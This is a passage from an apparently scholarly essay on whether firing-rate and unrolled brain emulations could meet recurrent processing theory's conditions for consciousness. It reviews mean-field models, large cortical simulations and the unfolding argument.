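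A neuron that receives a steady input $h$ fires at some steady rate $F(h)$. Because all the neurons are alike and receive the same input, $F$ also gives the rate of the population. The remaining step is to assume that the population approaches this rate gradually, with a time constant $T$:

$$T\,\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + F\big(I + w\,r(t-d)\big)$$

The two-area equations in the discussion of conduction delays have this form, with $F$ as a straight line. *The mean field approach for populations of spiking neurons* (La Camera, 2021) models the cortex as several such subgroups, each with its own rate.

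The populations in a firing-rate model can be any size. An area-level model has one rate for the whole of V1 and another for V4. A finer model might have one rate for each small patch of V1 neurons that share a receptive field and a preferred orientation. A neuron-level model gives every neuron its own rate and keeps the real wiring between them. It replaces each neuron's spikes with its expected firing rate, without averaging over neurons. This is reasonable if the receiving cell has thousands of inputs and no single spike matters much.

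| Does the model keep it? | One rate per area | One rate per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Loops between areas, with their delays | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback that changes a response's gain | Yes, as a rule | Yes, as a rule |
| Slow receptor currents | Roughly | Roughly |
| Differences between neurons in an area | No | Yes |
| Which neuron connects to which | No | Yes |
| The moment of each spike | No | No |
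| Synchrony and shared fluctuations | No | No |

The approximation introduces a real error in the case of NMDA receptors. Suppose an image excites half the neurons in a population to −40 mV while the other half stay at −65 mV. Identical feedback through NMDA channels produces a current of 1 unit in an idle neuron and 2.4 units in an excited one. A model that tracks only the average voltage, −52.5 mV, gives about 1.6 units for every neuron. A neuron-level model can avoid this error by estimating each neuron's voltage from its input.

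### When the average misleads

The derivation assumed that neurons fire independently. Suppose 1,000 neurons, each firing 10 spikes per second, all project to a cell that fires only if it receives at least 300 spikes within 10 ms. If they fire independently, the cell receives about 100 spikes per 10 ms and stays silent. If they all fire together every 100 ms, the cell receives 1,000 spikes at once and fires ten times a second. The neurons' average rate over a second is the same in both cases. A rate measured over very short intervals would show the synchronous bursts as sharp peaks, but the equation for $r$ has no mechanism for generating them.

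Even in an infinitely large population, neurons do not necessarily fire independently. *Physical blowups via buffered time change in a mean-field neural network* describes networks of excitatory neurons in which a sizeable fraction of the population can spike at the same instant. At that instant the firing rate is infinite, and the smooth equation no longer applies.

*Firing rate equations require a spike synchrony mechanism* (2017) reports that the classical rate equations miss the rapid oscillations produced by networks of inhibitory neurons with fast synapses. These oscillations arise because the firing rate interacts with the voltages of neurons that have not yet reached threshold. A modeller could make the classical equations oscillate by adding a delay, but the oscillations would then have a different cause.

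Some newer models recover part of what classical firing-rate models leave out. *A multiple timescales approach to bridging spiking- and population-level dynamics* (2018) describes models that track the degree of synchrony alongside the firing rate, and *Mind the Last Spike* (2019), a review of rate models, cites one that produces patterns of activity the classical equations do not. These are still population models, so a model can include synchrony without simulating individual spikes.

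The classical equations are more accurate when synapses are slow. For the inhibitory network, they converge to the fuller equations as the synapses slow down, but the match breaks down when the neurons' input changes over time. The feedforward sweep is a sudden change in input. Much of it arrives through fast AMPA currents, and most neurons pass it on after a single spike. The activity that follows lasts longer and depends partly on the slower NMDA currents. Rate models should therefore be least accurate during the feedforward sweep, which Lamme considers unconscious.

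### The case for accepting a rate model

The argument runs as follows:

1. RPT requires loops and organised perception, and does not mention spikes.
2. Most of the evidence that links loops to seeing consists of average firing rates or of signals summed over many neurons.
3. A rate model can contain the loops and reproduce the late activity that accompanies seeing.
4. So a rate model can have everything that RPT says experience depends on, given background conditions.

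Fink's formulation of the theory fits the first premise, because it mentions only feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Lamme emphasises a function, perceptual organisation, but does not tie it to a particular kind of signal. However, every loop he studied runs on spikes, so he had no need to say whether they were essential. Kozuch's suggestions about stability support both answers, because a rate model can settle into a self-sustaining pattern, but the classical kind cannot represent synchronous firing.

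The premise about evidence is true but supports less than it seems to, because experimenters typically measure figure-ground modulation by counting spikes and averaging the counts over many trials. This removes most information about precise timing before anyone can test whether timing is related to seeing.

Human recordings have a similar limitation. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combined masking with EEG and brain scans to isolate the contribution of recurrence. It found effects from about 100 ms in early visual cortex, and at about 175 and 300 ms in the lateral occipital cortex. Recurrence added persistent activity rather than brief bursts, with components in the theta to beta range (roughly 4 to 30 Hz). A rate model can easily follow changes that slow. But EEG detects slow activity summed over many neurons much better than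 fast or local activity, so these results cannot rule out a role for spike timing.

The premise about late activity holds only if the model has enough populations. Suppose V1 has two populations with the same input $I$, one for a patch of the image inside the square and one for a patch of background. If feedback from a higher area has a loop strength of 0.5 for the figure patch and zero for the background patch, both rates rise together at first, and then the figure patch's rate climbs to $2I$ while the background's stays at $I$. This is a simple form of late figure-ground modulation, but the modeller chose which patch would receive feedback. A model that also works out which patch belongs to the figure needs more populations and suitable connections between them, though that task does not obviously require spikes.

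An area-level model can't produce the modulation. Moving the textured square changes which V1 neurons fire more, but it hardly changes the average over V1. The signal central to the evidence for RPT is a difference between neurons in the same area, which an area-level model doesn't represent.

### The case against

One objection is that a single variable cannot contain the interactions of the thousands of neurons it represents. A V1 neuron excites particular neurons in V2, some of which excite it in return. An area-level model replaces all these loops with one loop between two variables. If experience depends on neurons acting on one another, a model without individual neurons might lack it even if it predicts their average activity perfectly.

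This objection is weaker under the conditions that make the average accurate. Rates work well where each neuron responds to the total activity of a large group and hardly at all to any particular member, because the average then captures nearly everything in the group that affects any one neuron. The objection has more force where a few strong connections or a precise pattern of wiring matter, but there the area-level model would also make wrong predictions. The remaining objection is that the causal interactions matter even when they make no difference to the dynamics, which is close to the wiring reading of RPT.

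Another objection is that an average firing rate can track experience without constituting it, just as the noise in a football stadium rises when the home team scores but is not itself the goal. Wiens thinks there is strong evidence that recurrence may be necessary for phenomenal consciousness, but that it is unclear whether it is sufficient. If researchers cannot show that recurrent spiking is sufficient, they have even less reason to think that its average is.

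However, some averages constitute a property rather than just indicate it. A gas's temperature is a measure of its molecules' average energy of motion, so two gases with the same average have the same temperature whatever the individual molecules are doing. RPT doesn't specify whether experience is like temperature or like a goal in this respect. The stadium example therefore shows that a correlation is not enough, but it doesn't show that a rate model lacks experience.

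The objection from content is the most damaging to area-level models. Seeing an orange tangerine differs from seeing a blue plate, but both may produce the same average rate in V4. Fink describes an experiment in which each eye receives a picture of a face, red against green for one eye and with the two colours swapped for the other. People see only one of the two images at a time, and on Lamme's account recurrent processing supports the image they see. The V4 rate could be the same whichever face that is. A model with a separate rate for each neuron, or for each group of neurons that prefer a given colour, avoids this problem.

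### How fine the organisation must be

David Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, the conclusion of his silicon-chip argument, covers only systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation. He describes a system's organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on outside input. A rate model has such an organisation, but its components and states differ from those of the spiking network.

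Chalmers requires a level of detail fine enough to determine how the system behaves and is disposed to behave. He usually discusses neurons, but he allows that a coarser level might suffice or a finer one might be necessary. By his standard, a rate model could qualify if the average rates determined the brain's behaviour. They would not determine it wherever synchrony changed what the person did next.

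His thought experiment also gives a way to test a neuron-level model. If one neuron is replaced with a unit that sends out a smooth current proportional to its firing rate, and the neurons that receive this current fire as before, the replacement has preserved that neuron's role. A neighbour whose inputs pass through slow NMDA receptors would fire almost as before, because the receptors smooth out the spikes anyway. A neighbour that detects coincidences through fast AMPA receptors might stop firing. After enough replacements that disrupt firing in this way, the person's behaviour could change, and Chalmers's argument would no longer apply.

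The gradual-replacement argument is harder to make when one shared average replaces a thousand neurons. The original neurons responded to different parts of the scene, but their replacements would all send the same signal. Neighbouring neurons would receive different input after the first replacement, so there would be no reason to expect the experience to stay the same.

Chandaria and colleagues treat a coarser description as one that groups together many detailed states, as temperature groups together many arrangements of molecules. The critical level is then the coarsest description that keeps everything relevant to consciousness. A rate model groups together all spike patterns that share the same rates, so its critics must show that two patterns in the same group could differ in experience. Nobody has shown that they could or that they couldn't. Linssen and Koene remark that a real system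 has no unique, built-in level of description, and that a modeller chooses one to suit a purpose. That is good advice for predicting behaviour, but the modeller's purpose can't determine whether the model feels anything.

### How recent assessments count recurrence

Chandaria and colleagues list two versions of the recurrence indicator. The computational version requires feedback loops in the algorithm, with information flowing widely around them. The hardware version requires physical components that influence each other at the same time, and they specify that sequential feedback is not enough. A rate model with many populations would meet the computational version. On a conventional computer, neither a rate model nor the most detailed spiking model would meet the hardware version.

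Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, also score recurrence in more than one way. Their model combines 13 perspectives on consciousness, which they call stances, and estimates how strongly the evidence about a system supports each. The "pure" recurrent stance depends mainly on whether signals loop back to earlier stages, whatever the signals are about. The "perceptual" stance also gives weight to biological similarity and to whether the system integrates information into unified representations. Neither stance includes spikes among its features.

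Experts rate each system on 206 indicators, which supply the evidence about it. Starting from a probability of 1 in 6 for every system, the pure stance gave humans 0.6, the lowest human score on any stance, and gave ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 0.03. The evidence raised the probability for large language models of 2024 on the pure stance and three others, but lowered it on the perceptual stance. The pure stance's result for language models is fragile, though, because from a starting probability of one half, the probability rose or fell depending on how firmly the modellers held that starting point.

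Shiller and colleagues have not scored brain emulations, which they leave to future work, but their published weights indicate how a rate model might score. Under the pure stance, certainty that a system is recurrent would multiply the odds of consciousness by 45, raising a probability of 1 in 6 to about 0.9. This increase would apply to both area-level and neuron-level models.

If we count only recurrence, integration and biological similarity, an area-level model with recurrence alone would score about 0.45 on the perceptual stance, and a neuron-level model with all three would score about 0.95. These figures assume that the assessor is certain which features each model has. Shiller and colleagues instead infer features from indicators, which is why even humans score only 0.6 on the pure stance. They also warn against taking the probabilities literally, so the ranking of the two models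 is more informative than the numbers.

Their method also adds up features separately, and they acknowledge that on some theories, possibly including RPT, features count only in combination. If experience requires loops that organise a scene, an area-level model should get no credit for loops that don't do this.

### Verdicts on the four readings

| Reading of RPT | One rate per area | One rate per neuron |
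|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Depends on the hardware | Depends on the hardware |
| Dynamical | Probably not | Plausibly, unless synchrony matters |
| Functional | No | Yes, if it organises scenes as people do |
| Biological | No | Only on a loose version, with added receptor variables |

On the wiring reading, the hardware matters more than whether the model uses firing rates or spikes. A rate model could qualify if it were built from analogue circuits that act on one another in loops, but even a spiking model could not qualify if it ran on an ordinary computer. Someone who thinks the loops must also match the brain's in number and arrangement would reject an area-level circuit, because it has only a few parts.

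The functional reading excludes area-level models because they cannot represent where a figure is or what colour it has. A finer model, with a rate for each preferred feature in each patch of V1, might qualify without a separate rate for every neuron.

On the biological reading, a firing-rate model could give each neuron-level unit a variable for the state of its NMDA receptors and let synapses change with the firing rates of the neurons they connect. It could not reproduce forms of learning in which a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on which of the two neurons fired first, often by less than 20 ms. The model would be too coarse if Lamme's suggestion about synaptic change depends on that kind of learning, and no model would qualify if experience requires living tissue.

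Whether a firing-rate model qualifies is least clear under the dynamical reading. In a neuron-level rate model, the modelled neurons influence one another in loops, with delays and slow currents, and the model reproduces the slow time course that most of the evidence describes. Whether that is "the right time course" depends on the role of synchrony. An experimenter could investigate this by comparing trials in which an animal's V1 neurons fire at the same average rates but with different degrees of synchrony. If the animal detected the figure equally often in both, rates would look sufficient for detection, though Linton's distinction between detecting and experiencing would still apply. If detection varied with synchrony, a classical rate model would be missing something that matters to seeing, and the modeller would need either spikes or an extra variable for synchrony.

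## What existing large models of cortex preserve

Neuroscientists have built firing-rate and spiking models that link dozens of cortical areas, mostly to study how the wiring of cortex shapes its activity. None of them were trying to produce experience, but their models indicate how much of cortical feedback modellers can include today and how much they have to guess. For RPT, the main question about each model is whether an image can trigger activity that travels up from V1 and partly returns, because connections that could carry such activity are not enough.

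### The main models

Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, simulated 32 areas of macaque cortex involved in vision, from V1 to two frontal areas. The model represents each area as a patch of one square millimetre with the natural density of neurons and synapses, for a total of 4.13 million point neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Nearly every area has separate excitatory and inhibitory populations in layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. Signals travel between areas at 3.5 m/s, so delays grow with distance, up to about 25 ms. On a supercomputer, the model took about 12 minutes to simulate one second. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* describes running it on a cluster of graphics processors instead. Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of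 human cerebral cortex*, applied the same approach to human cortex.

In 2016, Jorge Mejias and colleagues built a coarser model, a rate model of 30 macaque areas. Each area has an upper and a deep module, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory firing rate. According to Schmidt and colleagues, feedback in this model excites the deep layers on balance and inhibits the upper ones, which reflects a hypothesis that feedback to the upper layers carries predictions and suppresses the signals those predictions explain. The model reproduces the pattern of fast rhythms running forward and slow rhythms running back, though later recordings from V1 showed that pattern only in some conditions.

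Neither model gives feedback its own type of receptor. All excitatory currents in Schmidt's neurons fall to about a third of their peak within half a millisecond, whereas an NMDA current takes about 100 ms to fall that far. Ulysse Klatzmann and colleagues (2025) built a population-level model of macaque cortex in which fast AMPA receptors carry signals forward and slow NMDA receptors sustain activity through feedback. Their model performs a detection task, so a stimulus does activate its feedback loops. It is one of the closest matches to Lamme's suggestion about receptors, but the researchers, who include Dehaene, built it to explain the sudden spread of activity that workspace theory, a rival to Lamme's, equates with conscious access.

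Other groups have modelled less cortex in more detail. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, published a model of part of mouse V1 in two versions. In one, the neurons at the centre have branches, and in the other every neuron is a point. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, each neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position and connections, so a modeller can compare the two to find out what the branches contribute. In *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* (2023), Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues added feedback from LM, a higher visual area, to the branched version.

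The largest detailed simulation to date covers the whole mouse cortex. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and their co-workers ran it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and presented it in November 2025. The *Publication* page for Neulite, the software they used, gives its size as 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and GeekWire (2025) reports that the simulation ran 32 times slower than real time. A less detailed model, described in *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex*, covers one hemisphere and runs on a desktop computer with a graphics processor.

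| Model | Cortex covered | What it simulates | What travels between V1 and higher areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque rate model (2016) | 30 areas | Four firing rates per area | Rhythms, with no image |
| Macaque spiking model (2018) | 32 areas | 4.13 million point neurons | Spontaneous bursts, with no image |
| Mouse V1 with LM feedback (2023) | Part of V1 | 51,978 neurons with branches and 178,946 point neurons | Recorded feedback from LM, and nothing in return |
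| Macaque model with NMDA feedback (2025) | Visual to frontal areas | Populations in each area | The response to a stimulus |
| Whole mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 86 regions | 9 million neurons with branches | Resting activity |
| Mouse hemisphere on a desktop computer | One hemisphere | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons | Waves driven by random input to layer 4 |

Judging by the table, a model's size and detail have little to do with whether an image activates its recurrent loops, and the model where this works best has no individual neurons.

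### Macaque visual cortex at rest

Nobody has traced every connection in a macaque's visual cortex, so Schmidt and colleagues assembled their model's wiring from several sources. For connections inside each area, they adapted an earlier model of a small circuit in cat V1 to the thickness and cell density of each macaque area. For connections between areas, they combined a database of older tracing studies with counts of neurons from newer dye injections. These sources establish whether a connection exists for 76% of the pairs of visual areas. Where nobody had counted the neurons, they estimated the number of synapses from the distance between areas, because connections become exponentially sparser with distance.

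They also had to decide which neurons receive feedback. Tracing studies indicate the layers in which feedback axons end, but a neuron with its cell body in layer 4 can have dendrites in the layers above. The modellers therefore used reconstructions of cat neurons to divide the synapses in each layer among all the neurons with dendrites there. As a result, layer 4 neurons receive a lot of feedback in the model, and an analysis of which populations influenced which found that feedback acted mostly on layers 4 and 6. But in the V1 recordings from monkeys that traced curves, the extra firing was weakest in layer 4. The model's anatomy may be right and its feedback effects still wrong, because a point neuron can't treat an input to a distant branch differently from one next to the cell body.

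The strength of feedback was largely a guess. Schmidt and colleagues write that there is no comprehensive knowledge of how synapses between areas compare in strength with synapses inside an area. They multiplied the strength of all connections between areas by a single factor and tried different values. With a factor of 1, the areas hardly interacted. At 2 or above, most populations eventually fired at unrealistically high rates. They settled on 1.9, and further doubled the strength of connections between areas that ended on inhibitory neurons. In an earlier, separate step, they had changed the number of inputs per neuron by 11.3% on average, to keep the deep layers from falling almost silent without causing runaway activity across the network.

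With these settings, the firing rates and slow fluctuations in the model's V1 resemble those of 140 neurons recorded in a macaque's V1, although the model has too much activity between 20 and 40 Hz. The pattern of correlations between its areas also resembles that in brain scans of six macaques, with a correlation of 0.44 between model and data, compared with 0.34 for the wiring alone, without simulation. Schmidt and colleagues chose the factor of 1.9 because it gave slow fluctuations without runaway activity, not to fit these data, so the match gives the model some independent support.

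Those recordings came from lightly anaesthetised monkeys that were shown no visual stimulus. Anaesthesia abolishes figure-ground modulation, so the model best reproduces a brain state in which, if RPT is right, the monkeys probably had little or no visual experience.

In the model, bursts of activity lasting up to several seconds spread across many areas, mostly in the feedback direction, starting in parietal cortex and reaching the early visual areas later. Schmidt and colleagues compare this pattern to the flow of activity during visual imagery and sleep. But the model's only input is random spikes, so its feedback doesn't represent any image. If activity travelling round cortical loops were enough for experience, the model would already have some. Defenders of RPT would probably reply that the model lacks content and background conditions.

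Adding an image would not be simple, because the connections inside each patch are random except for which populations they join. Neurons in the model's V1 have no positions in the visual field, so the model could not represent a square in one place and background in another. Schmidt and colleagues doubt that random wiring below the level of populations is enough to support the brain's computations. The model's patch of V1 has about 198,000 neurons, while the real area has around 300 million in each hemisphere.

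### Mouse V1 with recorded feedback

The Allen Institute's V1 model responds to images. It receives spikes from a model of the thalamus or from recordings of the thalamus, and its neurons prefer particular orientations and directions of motion, as real ones do. Rimehaug and colleagues tested it against recordings from mice that saw a bright flash filling the whole screen. Their probes measured spikes and the currents flowing into and out of cells at each depth of the cortex. The typical current pattern across 44 mice included a current into cells in the upper layers that started about 60 ms after the flash.

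The original model's firing rates were too high, so Rimehaug and colleagues adjusted the strengths of connections within V1 until the rates in every population fell within the range of real mice. The adjusted model's currents were still further from the typical pattern in mice than those of any real animal. On a scale where 1 is the distance between the typical pattern and the most unusual mouse, the original model scored 1.84 and the adjusted model 1.26.

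They then added feedback from LM, the higher area with the densest connections to V1. They placed its synapses on neurons in layers 2/3 and 5, including the far tips of the layer 5 neurons' dendrites. The error dropped to 0.41 and the firing rates stayed within the normal range. Feedback probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because they also moved some synapses on layer 6 neurons closer to the cell body. When LM was the model's only input, however, the expected current appeared in the upper layers.

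The model matched the firing rates of V1 for the first 100 ms without any feedback from other areas, so correct firing rates, at least in the response to a flash, are poor evidence that an emulation's feedback is right. Firing rates also hardly changed when Rimehaug and colleagues moved the incoming synapses on layer 4 neurons to the lower dendrites, although the currents changed a great deal.

The team had to guess the strength of the feedback, so they began with high values and multiplied them by factors between 0.05 and 0.5 until the firing rates looked right. The choice of target neurons is also approximate. *Distinct organization of two cortico-cortical feedback pathways* reports that axons from LM reach all the layers of mouse V1, though only slightly layer 4, and that in layer 2/3 they target somatostatin cells rather than VIP cells. This fits poorly with the mouse experiments on figure-ground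 perception, in which figures excited VIP cells and suppressed somatostatin cells. Perhaps VIP cells get their signal by some other route. Tests of the Allen model haven't settled this, because Rimehaug and colleagues used a flash and moving stripes, neither of which contains a figure.

The model's V1 receives image-driven activity from a higher area, LM, at about the right time and in roughly the right layers. But the model doesn't simulate LM. The feedback consists of spikes recorded from LM in 42 mice, and the same spikes would arrive even if the model's V1 were completely silenced. In those mice, the LM neurons were responding in part to their own V1, but the model includes only the feedback half of that loop, as a recording.

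On the dynamical reading, the model lacks the loop between V1 and LM. It does have loops within V1, since its neurons excite and inhibit one another in response to the flash. Lamme probably wouldn't count these as enough, because short-range interactions in V1 largely survive anaesthesia. On the functional reading, finding out whether the model organises a scene would require showing it one.

The model also lacks the calcium spikes in layer 5 dendrites that might be the cellular basis of RPT. Its dendrites have realistic shapes but are passive, so they conduct current without amplifying it. Feedback to their far tips changes the currents a probe would measure but can't trigger a calcium spike.

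### Whole-cortex simulations and small closed loops

The Fugaku simulation has the same limitation, since it uses what Neulite calls the perisomatic model, in which the active channels sit around the cell body. It includes V1 and all the higher visual areas, so in principle an image could drive activity up to those areas and feedback down to V1. But the animation in the Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows a cortex at rest. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, told GeekWire that the simulation lacks detailed sensory input, plasticity and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as acetylcholine that adjust the activity of whole regions.

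Arkhipov also said that a monkey's whole brain could fit on the same machine, but he warned that creating such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". Computing power seems to be less of an obstacle than data.

The desktop model of a mouse hemisphere illustrates the shortage of data. It specifies connections between individual neurons, but an algorithm generated them from measurements of which regions connect to which and where each type of neuron lies. The modellers wrote that they lacked the information to estimate conduction delays along the long fibres between areas. A reviewer objected that data on such connections usually include fibre length, and that others had already used it to calculate delays for the same mouse data. A modeller who cares about re-entry should probably side with the reviewer, since including rough delays is better than omitting them.

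Much smaller models do include a full loop between V1 and a higher area. *Top-Down Inputs Enhance Orientation Selectivity in Neurons of the Primary Visual Cortex* describes a spiking network with one layer for V1 and one for V2. V1 neurons drive V2 neurons, and V2 sends back diffuse feedback that changes how V1 neurons respond but can't make them fire. This feedback balances excitation and inhibition, which avoids the runaway activity that strong excitatory loops can produce. Schmidt and colleagues dealt with the same problem by strengthening the connections onto inhibitory neurons. The two-layer network has none of the detail of the large models, but it is closer to what RPT describes because its feedback depends on what its own V1 has just done.

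More detailed models of a single area usually leave out feedback that responds to the image. *Synaptic plasticity facilitates oscillations in a V1 cortical column model* represents feedback as an extra input current to layer 5, with a strength that the modellers set. Raising the strength weakened the oscillations in layer 4. Such a simulation can show what feedback of a given strength would do, but the strength can't change with the image.

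### Why none of them emulates a particular brain

All of these models describe a typical animal, and often a mixture of species. Schmidt's model of macaque cortex takes its local wiring from cats. The mouse V1 model received thalamic spikes from 32 mice and feedback from 42. Rimehaug and colleagues judged it against a pattern that accounts for only half the variation among their animals. One mouse whose responses they show almost entirely lacks the late currents, so an emulation of that mouse would be wrong if it perfectly matched the typical pattern.

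The same problem appears in the macaque scans. The model's correlations resembled those of an individual monkey more closely (0.39 on average) than the monkeys resembled one another (0.31), as a good average of the monkeys would. An emulation of one monkey should resemble that monkey more than it resembles the others.

Modelling a particular brain requires the wiring and the activity of the same animal. The best example is the MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse that was watching videos, then cut a cubic millimetre of the same visual cortex into thin slices and imaged it with electron microscopes. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. It includes parts of V1 and of three higher areas, among them LM, so it captures some of the loop that Rimehaug and colleagues had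 to replace with recordings from other mice.

Zhuokun Ding and colleagues compared the wiring with the recorded responses in these data and found that neurons with similar responses to the videos tended to connect to one another, including through feedback connections between areas. In Schmidt's model, by contrast, feedback connects to neurons within a population at random. Grouping the parts of a figure probably depends on feedback reaching neurons with related preferences, so a model with the right number of feedback synapses in the right layers could still fail to group those parts.

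Even MICrONS is far from enough for an emulation. People have checked and corrected the automatic reconstructions of only a fraction of the neurons. Errors in long axons do the most harm to feedback, because a single break can remove all of a neuron's connections to another area. Axons also leave the imaged cubic millimetre, and many LM neurons that project to this part of V1 lie outside it. Modellers can estimate each synapse's strength from its size in the images, but the images don't show which types of NMDA receptor it contains. The recorded calcium signals are also too slow to show the exact timing of spikes.

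The missing neuromodulators may be the most serious gap for RPT, because the brainstem sustains arousal partly by releasing them throughout the cortex. Schmidt and colleagues also left neuromodulation out. Without it, a modeller who copied every feedback connection in a mouse's visual cortex could still have no principled way to set the model to the state of an awake animal.

Progress on these gaps depends on a small field. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which Arkhipov co-wrote, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The report leaves aside questions about consciousness, as do most of the modelling papers, whose simplifications reflect other aims. Passive dendrites are a reasonable simplification in a model meant to explain the currents that a probe records, but on the biological reading of RPT they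 may remove the one part of the neuron that matters for consciousness.

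## Unrolled and compiled emulations

A modeller who had every connection in someone's visual cortex, including feedback, would still have to choose how a computer should run the model, and some options remove the loops. A programmer can convert a network with loops into one without them that gives the same answers, so nobody who talked to the emulation would notice. If experience depends on recurrent processing, this conversion might remove the experience.

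### How to remove a loop

The two-area loop that illustrated conduction delays is small enough to show how this works. If the time constant is 10 ms and signals take 12 ms to travel each way, a program that advances in steps of 1 ms calculates

$$r_1[n] = 0.905\,r_1[n-1] + 0.095\,\big(I[n] + w_{fb}\,r_2[n-12]\big)$$

$$r_2[n] = 0.905\,r_2[n-1] + 0.095\,w_{ff}\,r_1[n-12]$$

where $n$ is the number of the step. In each millisecond a rate moves 9.5% of the way towards the value that its inputs call for. An ordinary program keeps recent rates in memory and overwrites the oldest ones as it goes.

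To unroll the loop (philosophers usually say "unfold"), the programmer gives each step its own pair of units. For 300 ms of activity she needs 300 copies of the pair, or 600 units instead of 2. The area 1 unit in copy 100 receives input from the area 1 unit in copy 99 and the area 2 unit in copy 88, which received input from the area 1 unit in copy 76. All connections run from earlier copies to later ones. Area 2 still sends signals to area 1 with strength $w_{fb}$, but they arrive at a different area 1 unit from the one that sent the original signal. The rates are the same as in the loop.

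Lookup tables and replays are more drastic ways to remove the loop. A lookup table stores the right value of $r_1$ for every possible input sequence, so the computer only has to find the entry. Even if the input could only be on or off in each millisecond, a table covering 300 ms would need $2^{300}$ entries, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A replay stores the rates from one run, 600 numbers in this case, and reads them out in order.

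| Case | Source of $r_1$ at step 100 | If the image changes | If someone alters $r_2$ at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop run step by step | Earlier rates in memory, and the input | Response changes | $r_1$ changes from step 62 |
| Unrolled network | Units in copies 99 and 88, and the input | Response changes | $r_1$ changes from copy 62 |
| Lookup table | Entry for the inputs so far | Response changes | There is no $r_2$ to alter |
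| Replay | Recording | Response stays the same | $r_1$ stays the same |

A programmer can unintentionally move an emulation from one of these cases to another. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, often write out the steps of a loop one after another so the program runs faster, although it usually still overwrites the same memory. People who train recurrent networks normally keep the values from every step, as an unrolled network does. If the input is available during translation, a compiler can compute the answer then and put only that answer in the finished program, which then resembles a replay.

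### The unfolding argument

In 2018 Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, in *The Unfolding Argument*, a conference paper, used unrolling against Lamme's theory. Its subtitle was "Why Recurrent Processing Cannot Explain Consciousness". The full version, by Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, extends the attack to integrated information theory and every other theory that identifies consciousness with causal structure. It has four premises:

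1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these depend on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

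A recurrent network and its unrolled version give the same reports in every experiment. If a defender of a causal structure theory accepts that the unrolled version can be conscious, the theory is false. If she insists that it is unconscious, no experimental result supports her, and Doerig and colleagues consider the theory unscientific.

Their second premise rests on theorems showing that feedforward and recurrent networks can both approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. They also count magnetic pulses and implanted electrodes as inputs, so the premise covers experiments that stimulate the brain directly. As a practical example, they cite a feedforward network that played Atari video games at superhuman level, which other researchers later matched with a recurrent one.

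Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent areas that process sound in someone's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same spikes as the areas it replaces, so the rest of the brain works as before. The patient still says that she hears the rain and enjoys it, and she gives the same answers in every hearing test. RPT would imply that she hears nothing. The example assumes that the sound areas are fairly isolated from the rest of the brain, and for anyone who doubts this, they extend it to a wholly feedforward brain.

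Doerig and colleagues apply the unfolding argument to Lamme's figure-ground experiments. A feedforward network could give the same reports as a person who sees the textured square, and a network full of loops could report seeing nothing. The second case is less of a problem for Lamme, because he already thinks that people can have experiences they don't report. Doerig and colleagues would object that this answer makes the theory even harder to test.

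They do not apply the argument to theories that identify consciousness with a function. For workspace theory, they sketch a feedforward network in which each layer copies its content to the next and other processes can read the content at any layer. The content is still available throughout the system, so unrolling preserves the broadcast. They add that the argument would apply to workspace theorists too if they insisted on recurrence itself. In their view, brains are recurrent because the skull limits their size and a feedforward network usually needs many more neurons to do the same job.

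By the same reasoning, the argument fails against RPT on the functional reading. An unrolled emulation that groups lines into a square performs the perceptual function, so on this reading it can see the square. However, this reading implies that recurrence only saves space in the cortex, which is a large concession for recurrent processing theory.

### Whether reports are the only evidence

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) object in *When philosophical nuance matters* that the argument depends on behaviourism, although its proponents present themselves as functionalists. Behaviourists identify a mental state with dispositions to behave, whereas functionalists also consider how it relates to other internal states. Functionalists can therefore hold that two systems with the same behaviour differ mentally because they produce it through different internal steps.

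Usher and colleagues conclude that Doerig and colleagues' argument against RPT proves too much, since it would also rule out functionalist theories. Ned Block's imagined lookup table illustrates the problem. It stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, so it would talk as well as a person, yet Block thought it obvious that such a machine has no intelligence. It also broadcasts nothing, so workspace theorists should call it unconscious. But it would give the same reports as a conscious person, so by the standard applied to RPT, workspace theory would also be either false or unscientific. Doerig and colleagues can't dismiss the table as impossibly large, because they hold that the impracticality of an unrolled cortex doesn't weaken their own argument.

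A related objection concerns the third premise's exception for internal measurements. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feedforward chain that respond identically at a fixed delay. Under integrated information theory, the recurrent network scores 0.28 bits and the chain scores zero. Input-output trials at that delay could never distinguish the two, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four took about four trials. Distinguishing them is even easier in an emulation, because the operator can read the code.

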